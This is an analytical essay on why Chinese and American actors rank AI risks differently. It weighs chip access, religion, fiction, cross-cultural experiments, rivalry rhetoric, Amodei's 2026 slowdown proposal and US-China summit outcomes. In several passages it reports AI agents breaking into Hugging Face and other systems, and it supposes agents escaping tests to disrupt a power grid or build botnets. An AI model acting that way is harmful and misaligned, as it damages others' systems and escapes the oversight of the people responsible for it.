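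### Do beliefs follow chips, or justify having few of them?

Qian raises the possibility that self-interest shapes beliefs about AI progress. If automated coding were the main route to AGI, Chinese companies would be at a severe disadvantage, so they have an incentive to believe that robots, factories and practical experience matter more, and that progress will take long enough for China to obtain better chips. She suspects the same of Americans, who have plenty of chips and less manufacturing, and who favour a theory in which chips decide the outcome.

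Zhang Bo began working on embodied AI in the 1980s, long before the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, which suggests that the embodied view is more than an excuse for a shortage of chips. The shortage may have made his ideas more popular, and Qian thinks constraints, government policy and sincere belief probably developed together.

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported that respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave an even chance of this within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The survey grouped people by where they had studied, so some of the "Asian" researchers were probably working in California.

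The result shows that these Asian researchers, at least, had no long-standing belief that AI would progress slowly. It is compatible with the computing explanation, because in 2016 Chinese companies could still buy the same chips as their American rivals. However, expecting human-level AI soon evidently didn't make Asian researchers lead the campaign against extinction risk. To worry about that risk, people also need a reason to think such AI would be hard to control, which doesn't depend on how many chips they own.

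How people respond when they can get more chips is a better guide to what they believe. In 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with export rules, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably have taken every chip it could get. Some Chinese buyers, however, paid smugglers for chips, which suggests that they thought computing power mattered, though they may have wanted it to serve ordinary customers rather than to build AGI.

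## Religion, philosophy and fiction as explanations

According to a popular explanation, people learn from religion, philosophy and stories whether to imagine very capable AI as a companion or a rival. A company's supply of chips may affect how soon its staff expect such AI, but it doesn't explain which of the two they imagine.

### The argument from tradition

The explanation begins with ideas about how people relate to the rest of the world. Buddhists teach that nothing exists independently and that everything changes. Confucian thinkers describe a person through relationships, such as those between parents and children. In Shinto, Japan's native religion, spirits can live in rocks, trees and even tools. Someone who grew up with these ideas might see a talking machine as just another part of a connected world that is always changing.

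An opinion article in Asia Times argues that Chinese thinkers have long viewed intelligence as "a continuum within nature rather than a rival to humanity". Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, made a similar point to the *New York Times*, according to a summary on the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika. Liang said the old Chinese idea of the unity of heaven and humanity leads people to see technology more as a companion than as a destroyer.

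In the Bible, by contrast, God makes humans in his own image and gives them power over other creatures, so a thinking machine may seem to take a place reserved for people. Christians also have a detailed story about the end of the world, which ends in paradise for the saved. In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Ruby Thelot draws on Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who found the same pattern in the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected intelligent machines to free people from their bodies and bring about a paradise. The biblical story might therefore prepare people to expect a sudden and total change, whether wonderful or terrible.

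Religion, philosophy and fiction can explain AI priorities only if they affect how people imagine AI, and if that image affects which dangers people put first. Reasonable evidence supports the first link, but very little supports the second.

### The Tzu Chi Forum

The Tzu Chi Foundation began in Taiwan in 1966, after the Buddhist nun Cheng Yen saw a hospital refuse emergency care to an indigenous woman in childbirth. It now has hundreds of thousands of volunteers worldwide. In December 2025 it held a two-day forum in Hong Kong called "Technology for Goodness", which Hershock attended.

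Hershock describes speakers who cared more about AI's purpose than its output. Rey-Sheng Her, a senior official of the foundation, distinguished intelligence that finds the means to a goal from intelligence that generates values or purposes, and wanted developers to begin with purpose. Water Su, a former vice-president of Huawei, proposed judging AI by the six *paramitas*, virtues such as generosity and patience that Buddhists try to perfect. Academics from a local university recommended treating AI as a partner as well as a tool. Several speakers preferred open-ended collaboration to seeking a competitive edge.

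Peter Lee Ka-kit, who chairs a large property company, expected AI to take away people's jobs and sense of meaning. He thought a universal basic income would help only for a while, because ageing populations would leave governments unable to afford it. But he hoped AI could advance humanity's spiritual growth.

Hershock found a general and hopeful sense that AGI was coming soon. This is the most useful finding in his report for testing the cultural explanation, since it suggests people weren't calm merely because they expected slow progress. However, they seem to have had a mild kind of AGI in mind. They saw people managing teams of specialised AI agents as a major step towards it, which is very different from an AI that redesigns itself.

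Hershock summarises the forum's view of alignment by comparing it to raising a child, who begins with little knowledge of the world and learns how to behave as adults guide and correct her. He contrasts this with writing fixed moral rules into an AI system, which he considers the usual approach. But developers in San Francisco already train chatbots largely on examples and feedback about their answers, which is closer to correcting a child than to writing rules.

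The comparison also leaves out the differences between children and AI that most worry those developers. Children are born with a capacity for attachment, depend on their parents for years and can't make thousands of copies of themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI might wipe out humanity, made his own family comparison in 2025, when he suggested that people might survive only if AI cared for them as a mother cares for her baby. People outside the East therefore also think of AI in terms of relationships, and doing so doesn't always make people less afraid.

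The forum's audience was highly selective. According to the programme, Tzu Chi Charity Foundation's *Day 1* (2025), the organisers hoped to attract officials, executives, academics, charity workers and investors. The first three keynote speakers chaired or ran large businesses. The second day, described in Tzu Chi Charity Foundation's *Day 2* (2025), included a talk on investing in "technology for goodness" and a panel on mass adoption. No session title on either day refers to catastrophe or loss of control. People who attend such an event are likely to be hopeful about technology wherever they come from. Some participants came from the United States, including Chris Bush of the University of California, Berkeley, who gave a keynote, and Hershock, who sat on the ethics panel.

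Hershock also has a view to promote. He is a founding member of Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI, according to American University's *Peter D. Hershock, East-West Center*, and has given a talk called "Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?" His report is good evidence that some influential people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China talk about AI in Buddhist terms, but poor evidence that Buddhism made them hopeful. Light of Truth's *Hong Kong* (2025) reports that Asian Catholic bishops met in the same city the following week, and that Cardinal Stephen Chow told them to regard AI as a "gift from God" that people must use responsibly.

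### Novels and films

Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, thinks the people building AI in the West were "deeply shaped" by the science fiction they read when young. He told Thompson this was "sort of a hot take" and gave the example of *The Player of Games* by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, in which people live in great comfort alongside machines far more intelligent than they are. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, named two of SpaceX's landing platforms after spaceships in the novel.

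But Schneider was describing a utopia. Banks's readers may have learned that superhuman AI is possible and worth building, which would help explain Silicon Valley's focus on AGI. The region's fear of extinction would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from films such as *The Terminator*.

East Asian storytellers have imagined similar disasters. Osamu Tezuka created Astro Boy, the heroic robot child often cited in accounts of Japan's fondness for robots. In the late 1960s he also drew *Phoenix: Future*, in which the computers that govern humanity's last cities quarrel and start a nuclear war that kills almost everyone. The *Phoenix* series is full of Buddhist ideas about rebirth, so Tezuka evidently saw no conflict between those ideas and machines destroying humanity. In *The Wandering Earth 2*, one of the most successful Chinese films of 2023, an AI turns out to have engineered a series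 of global disasters. In *The AI Story Is Not Done*, the Chinese science-fiction writer Xia describes losing faith in such stories altogether.

Hollywood films about killer robots have been popular in Japan and South Korea for decades. Fiction could still explain part of the difference if Americans saw more of these stories or believed them more readily.

### Controlling AI or feeling connected to it

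Experiments can provide more evidence than a list of films. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey of 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one imagined use of AI, such as running a home, helping students or protecting wildlife, and rated how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected to it. Participants then described their ideal AI by making nine either-or choices, such as whether it would have emotions.

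| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI that sets the terms of interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Ge and colleagues explain the pattern through two ideas of the self. People with an "independent" idea see themselves as separate from their surroundings and want to control them, while people with an "interdependent" idea see themselves as part of their surroundings and are more willing to be influenced by them. The groups differed greatly over connection but only modestly over control, which Chinese participants still rated well above the middle of the scale.

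The samples were small and not very alike. The Chinese participants were about nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70% were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. A third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. The groups' preferences still differed after Ge and colleagues allowed for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI, though they acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. None of the six imagined uses involved weapons or an AI that resists shutdown, and someone who would like a tutor with feelings might still demand strict control over a system that runs a power grid.

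The African American results fit badly with the explanation's claims about Christianity. Black Americans are on average more devoutly Christian than white Americans, yet they cared more about connection with AI. Ge and colleagues' theory is compatible with this result because it doesn't depend on religion.

People's behaviour can differ from what they tell a survey. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 people in Japan, who played simple games for money in 2021, with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In one game, the first player can either stop at once, so that both players get 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then either share, so that both get 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

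Among American participants, 75% shared when the first player was a person who had trusted them, and 34% did when it was an AI agent. Among Japanese participants, the figures were 66% and 56%. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also felt guiltier, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

The best evidence on religion comes from *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which asked 3,781 people in Japan and the United States how acceptable it was to mistreat a humanlike robot, for example by shooting it with a pellet gun. Japanese participants objected more, though the difference was moderate. A randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more strongly than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time. More religious people objected more in Japan and less in the United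 States, but specific beliefs explained the answers better than religiousness did. Japanese participants who felt that objects have something like a soul were more protective of robots, while Americans who put humans at the centre of the world were less protective.

These results support the claim that tradition affects how people treat machines, but they don't show that it makes people less afraid. Someone who thinks it is wrong to shoot a robot may still worry about being harmed by one. In *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures*, East Asian participants who held animist beliefs, which credit objects with life or a soul, were more likely to attribute mental abilities to robots. Seeing a mind in a machine could even increase fear, because people who worry about loss of control also imagine a machine with a mind of its own.

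Other experiments found smaller differences, or none. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* that Americans and Japanese people blamed robots similarly for decisions in moral dilemmas. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants rated a service robot as warmer and more humanlike than Americans did, but no more competent, and fears of catastrophe depend mainly on competence. Karpus and colleagues also cite a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and South Korea viewed robots less positively than people in Western countries did, possibly because they had seen more real robots and expected less of them.

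### Exceptions within East Asia and the West

If East Asian tradition made people see machines as companions, Japan and South Korea should resemble each other and differ from the West. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot and rated how humanlike it was. Japan and South Korea fell in the same cluster as the United States and Germany, where ratings averaged 3.29. Ratings averaged 3.98 in the other cluster, made up of Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil.

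South Korea is an even harder case for the argument about Christianity. In its 2015 census, about 28% of people were Christian and 16% Buddhist. Only about 1% of people in Japan are Christian, yet Pew found a larger share of people there than in South Korea who were mainly concerned about AI. The San Francisco area is among the least Christian parts of the United States. People may keep the patterns of a religion after they stop believing in it, but if believers and unbelievers both count as evidence for the explanation, it is hard to say what would prove it wrong.

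People have also used the same traditions to support opposite policies. In the 19th century, some Chinese officials and villagers opposed railways and telegraph lines because they would disturb *feng shui*, the harmony between people and the landscape. Liang uses much the same idea of unity with nature to explain why Chinese people are at ease with AI. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement that began in Japan, campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, while other Buddhists hope AI will aid spiritual growth. In 2025 lectures in San Francisco, Peter Thiel used the biblical Antichrist to warn against people who would halt science out of fear.

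Thinkers within one tradition disagree too. According to Big Think, the Mohists, a school of ancient Chinese philosophers, defended invention against the Confucian ideal of passing on what one has received. In *What's left for us after AI?*, Bertrand (2026) reports that Zhao Tingyang, a prominent philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that making AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". His view is nearly the opposite of the one Hershock heard at the Tzu Chi Forum. An AI that learns from people could pick up greed and cruelty as well as kindness, as a child can from her parents.

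Attitudes have also changed much faster than religions do. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, with no comparable growth in Christianity. Sheehan describes Chinese anxiety about employment building over about four years, though he calls his account largely impressionistic. By July 2026, Semafor was describing a "morbid obsession with being left behind" by AI. In September, Chinese regulators updated their AI safety framework again, and the new version echoed some of Silicon Valley's fears about self-improving systems, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

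Recent history may account for some of what people attribute to ancient philosophy. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* describes how Chinese people lived through rapid growth and extreme insecurity within a single decade. Someone whose parents lost their jobs at a state factory in the 1990s and later grew richer than they had ever expected could learn from that experience, rather than from a Confucian classic, that upheaval is normal. Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* offers a political explanation, attributing China's approach to the goal of national development and the party's need for legitimacy without invoking religion.

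### The "Eastern mind" as a stereotype

Critics object that talk of an "Eastern" way of thinking assumes that more than a billion people think alike. It can also make a government's choices look like the natural wishes of its people. In 1994 Singapore's former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Western-style democracy did not suit East Asians because they valued family and order so highly. Kim Dae-jung, who later became president of South Korea, replied in the same journal that Asia had democratic traditions of its own. He cited the Confucian philosopher Mencius on the people's right to overthrow a bad ruler.

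A stereotype can also become an excuse for ignoring an argument. Some people in China dismiss warnings about the end of the world as typically Western, according to Minval Politika. They may be right about where the warnings come from, but an AI system that evades shutdown is equally dangerous whether or not Christian ideas about the apocalypse inspired the first warnings about it. Similarly, the age of the belief that machines are companions does not make it more reliable.

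Hershock and Ge both anticipate the criticism. Hershock rejects the Cold War picture of an "Eastern mind" that subordinates the individual to the group. Ge and colleagues write that cultural groups are not "essentialized or monolithic" and that their ideas change over time. On this view, culture makes some thoughts come more easily but does not determine what anyone concludes. Karpus's results fit this view, since 44% of the Japanese participants took the money from a trusting AI and 34% of the Americans shared it. Such a difference in emphasis could affect which problem a conference discusses first or which project a donor notices, even though many people on each side would have chosen differently.

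Researchers could test how much religion influences views of AI risk by asking Christian, Buddhist and non-religious AI developers in South Korea how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. They live under the same government, read the same news and have access to similar chips. If their answers hardly differed, religion would be a poor explanation for the much larger difference in views between Beijing and San Francisco.

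## How rivalry shapes what each side says

Officials in Beijing and executives in San Francisco are competitors, and either can gain from a claim about AI's dangers whether or not it is true. A country in the lead may benefit from safety rules that also hold its rivals back, while a country that is behind may benefit from calling those rules unfair. Both may believe what they say, so having a motive is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false.

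Suppose one country's best AI model scores six points higher than another's, and both countries normally improve by ten points a year. Different kinds of restraint would affect that lead very differently.

| | Leader's gain per year | Follower's gain per year | Leader's advantage after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 10 | 10 | 6 points |
| Both slow by half | 5 | 5 | 6 points |
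| Only the leader slows | 5 | 10 | −4 points |
| Both slow, and chip controls slow the follower further | 5 | 3 | 10 points |

A politician in the leading country will warn that slowing down alone would leave it four points behind, while one in the other country will warn about chip controls, which widen its disadvantage from six points to ten. If both countries slowed down equally, the gap would stay the same, but each would need a way to check that the other was slowing down.

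### The race argument in Washington

In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch.

American companies have since used competition with China to argue for many different things:

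- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. He was there because a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that Senate Bill 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.
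- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan. It used the rivalry to support faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data.

The argument in the copyright request applies to much more than copyright. If Chinese developers train on books without paying, American developers who have to pay do face an extra cost. But the same reasoning counts against any American rule that Chinese companies don't have to follow, including rules on pollution or child safety, so it can't be used to tell which rules are worth having.

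Whether safety rules would make the United States lose the AI race with China depends on how much they slow American companies down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. If American companies had to spend a tenth of their computing power on safety tests, they would still have nine times as much as China for everything else. Their lead in finished models is only about seven months, and a rule that delayed every release by a month would cut it to six. A rule that slowed progress by a tenth would be more serious, because the lead would keep shrinking for as long as the rule lasted, but Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down too.

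Companies have also used the race to argue for government restrictions on others. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about export controls, and each holds the position that suits its business. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese models, wants tighter controls.

People worried about catastrophic risk helped to create those controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it needs. The magazine Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra among those whose work led to the Biden administration's rules of October 2022. Chhabra (2025) later told senators that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", which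 explains why chips became the target. Transformer also reports that its own main funder, Open Philanthropy, funded two of the think tanks that shaped American policy on China. The foundation also paid for much early AI safety research.

The race argument has also affected debate in China. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

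### From an employees' letter to Amodei's essay

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter on the website Pacing the Frontier. Many people in such jobs own shares that could fall if progress slowed, so the letter is harder to dismiss as marketing, although some may think a serious accident would cost them more. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter and borrowed its phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

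He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

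Amodei didn't ask companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps, which they and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Governments would have to help, since some of this coordination would be legally difficult.
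3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists protection against model theft and distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Amodei expected these measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

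The controls are closely tied to the rest of Amodei's plan. He hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous. American companies have a shorter lead than that, so they could slow down by that much and stay ahead only if China slowed down too, either because it agreed to or because it lacked chips. Someone who didn't mind China taking the lead could support the slowdown without the controls, but Amodei regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger in itself.

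### "A Cold War playbook"

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, days after three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The next day, China's minister of state security published his own essay on AI's dangers, and the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, printed an editorial about Amodei.

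The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the Global Times' editors granted that Amodei's essay might look like a rational statement about safety, but called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. They objected to the measures on chips, distillation and the theft of models. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reports that they accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate with Beijing afterwards. They also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI worldwide, so a Communist Party newspaper treated loss of control as a real danger even while attacking an American safety proposal.

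The government replied on Monday. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about the essay, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. He did not deny that AI was dangerous, and he called on all parties to work together. The commerce ministry went further and called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. On the same day, Trump denounced efforts to slow AI down.

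Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the paper that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. He argued that a company whose product will decide a nation's security becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business.

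The reaction looks broader than it was. The words "hostile" and "groundless" in headlines from People's Daily (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026) and Russia's Sputnik come from a single commentator, Xiang Ligang, in one Global Times report. These articles are good evidence of the official line but weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers in general thought.

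### Does the charge fit the essay?

The Global Times was right that Amodei wants to hold China back. But he says this openly and gives a period of years, so the accusation of a secret agenda fails. The idea that safety was only a pretext is also weak, because most of his plan applies to American companies. Outside evaluators at Anthropic's offices would not help contain China, and limits on American progress would make containment harder. Amodei had also been working on AI's risks since at least 2016, long before he had a company to protect.

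Amodei's motives may still be mixed. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and limiting the pace of progress would tend to keep Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings that range from a marketing ploy to a sincere proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's plan, so rivals didn't see it simply as an attack on them. But all three run American companies that would benefit if China got fewer chips.

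Some Western critics agree with part of the Chinese complaint. In June, the technology site The Decoder had described an earlier essay by Amodei as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of promoting an AI Cold War and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

The more practical objection is that the plan asks for China's help while giving China reasons to refuse it. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci thinks it unrealistic to call a government a "grave danger" and expect it to negotiate. He says that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but that putting them first leaves less room for a deal. The Toda Peace Institute objects to building the plan around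 democracies because risks on the scale Amodei describes would extend beyond their borders. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on how to verify AI agreements before the next major leap in capability.

Anthropic takes the opposite view of leverage in a post about AI leadership in 2028, arguing that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if America keeps its advantage in computing. A weaker country may want a deal before it falls further behind, but it may also refuse one that would make its weakness permanent. Amodei cites the arms limitation talks with the Soviet Union as a precedent, but those began in 1969, when the Soviet missile force was catching up with America's. This is only one case, but it doesn't support the idea that a wide lead makes a rival more willing to negotiate.

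In November, Amodei (2026) held to both parts of his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applauding new steps towards cooperation with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls". He also proposed American laws that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. A Chinese official could fairly reply that a chip ban affects a company in Hangzhou the same way whether the ban's American supporters are worried about catastrophe or about Chinese competition.

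### What the governments agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies.

| Outcome | Where it comes from | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | What the two sides will discuss |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | What counts as an incident |
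| Humans involved in military decisions | US Treasury secretary's television interview, November | Which decisions, and how involved |
| Keeping AI under human control | Chinese state media's account of what Xi told Trump, November | Whether Trump agreed to anything |
| AI for jobs, health care and small businesses | Text adopted by APEC leaders, November | What members will do, since it isn't binding |

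Only the APEC text is known to have been adopted by both governments. A fact sheet is one government's account, and an interview is one official's.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That system would cover less than a channel for all serious accidents, but the White House did not say which version the two sides had accepted. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

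Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he said before the Shenzhen trip that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the military use of AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

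Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. If a general ordered an attack with 1,000 drones that then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the second version because a human launched it, but it would break the first because no human approved the individual targets.

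Even the stricter version might achieve little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target takes part in the decision but may not exercise much judgement. The American side is under pressure too. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September the US defence department announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

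According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. This proposal covers far more than weapons, but it was Xi's rather than a joint commitment. Trump came closer to confirming a shared aim when he told reporters that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he added that he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

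Meanwhile, the US government had moved closer to Amodei's position on chips. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Amodei had asked for action on both in September. There is no evidence that his essay caused the decision, and Washington still licensed sales of one of Nvidia's less advanced chips. But the chip restrictions, which Beijing objected to, were becoming binding policy faster than the part of his plan that would slow American companies.

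### What "super intelligence" means in these texts

The White House says that both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term, though in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting Xi still called it AI. In writing about catastrophic risk, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The administration uses the term for AI in general, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could cover issues such as deepfakes. The name doesn't show that either government has accepted the fears of people who use the word in its older sense.

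VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to "ban artificial superintelligence", by which she means a future system that people might be unable to control. Under the administration's definition of the term, her ban would also cover spam filters.

Ansari was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, who had bought the advertisement about winning the AI war and is now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November, Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He may have changed his mind, or he may have believed all along that America should win a race that could end dangerously. Either way, nobody could have inferred his views on loss of control from what he said while selling to the Pentagon.

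### What APEC's leaders left out

China chaired APEC in 2026 and had promoted AI governance, but little of it survived in the leaders' text, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) titles the *APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook*. *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), from the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that the leaders merely praised APEC's efforts to "advance discussions" on AI, such as its own AI initiative. *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), from China's City News Service, presents the same text as a roadmap for AI governance but acknowledges that APEC's framework is voluntary.

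The details are mostly about benefits and everyday harms. Leaders endorsed a separate statement on using new technology to support employment, and called for digital tools in health care, public services and small businesses. According to the Russian magazine Profil, they also recognised the risks of data leaks, online fraud and illegal uses of AI. None of these three accounts mentions catastrophic risk.

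This wording probably reflects APEC's purpose, which is to promote trade, more than East Asian priorities. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all belong to APEC, but the United States and Russia adopted the same words. The previous year's declaration, published in The Korea Herald's *Full text of 2025 APEC leaders' Gyeongju Declaration* (2025), also mentions AI in connection with labour markets and customs procedures. The 21 member economies can agree more easily on jobs and fraud than on limits on the most capable models, which only a few of them can build.

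### Fears the two governments share

Different priorities did not prevent agreement in 2026. Washington readily endorsed AI for clinics and small businesses, and Beijing was willing to discuss human control. Both governments rejected a slower pace, but for opposite reasons. Trump said it would help China, and Chinese state media said it was designed to hurt China. Both were mainly worried about falling behind. Even a government that cared only about preventing extinction would face the same problem if it couldn't check what its rival was doing.

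An incident channel avoids this problem because it doesn't change the gap between the countries. If AI agents escaped from a test in California and began to shut down part of a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack and retaliate. A quick message explaining what had happened and how to block the agents could prevent that. The two sides would not have to agree on how likely extinction is, and neither would have to give up any chips.

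A government can't warn another about an AI escape until its companies have discovered the escape and reported it. OpenAI needed several days to find that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. Neither China's AI rules nor California's law yet requires companies to report every escape. A government that knows about an escape may also prefer to keep quiet, because reporting it would reveal what its companies' models can do.

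Cyberattack is a less promising basis for cooperation than it first appears, because each government mostly fears the other, as the Chinese security minister's essay showed. In his November interview, Bessent said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend the country. His claim about Chinese models was wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their own agents. A government that sees the other as the main threat has a reason to build better cyberweapons before it shares anything.

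Loss of control is different because neither government would gain from it. A test of whether a model resists shutdown would help both Chinese and American engineers, and publishing it would reveal much less than sharing a list of flaws in a power company's software. Bessent's plan to share testing practices could start with such tests. Sharing them would need far less trust than a joint slowdown, which would require each country to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.
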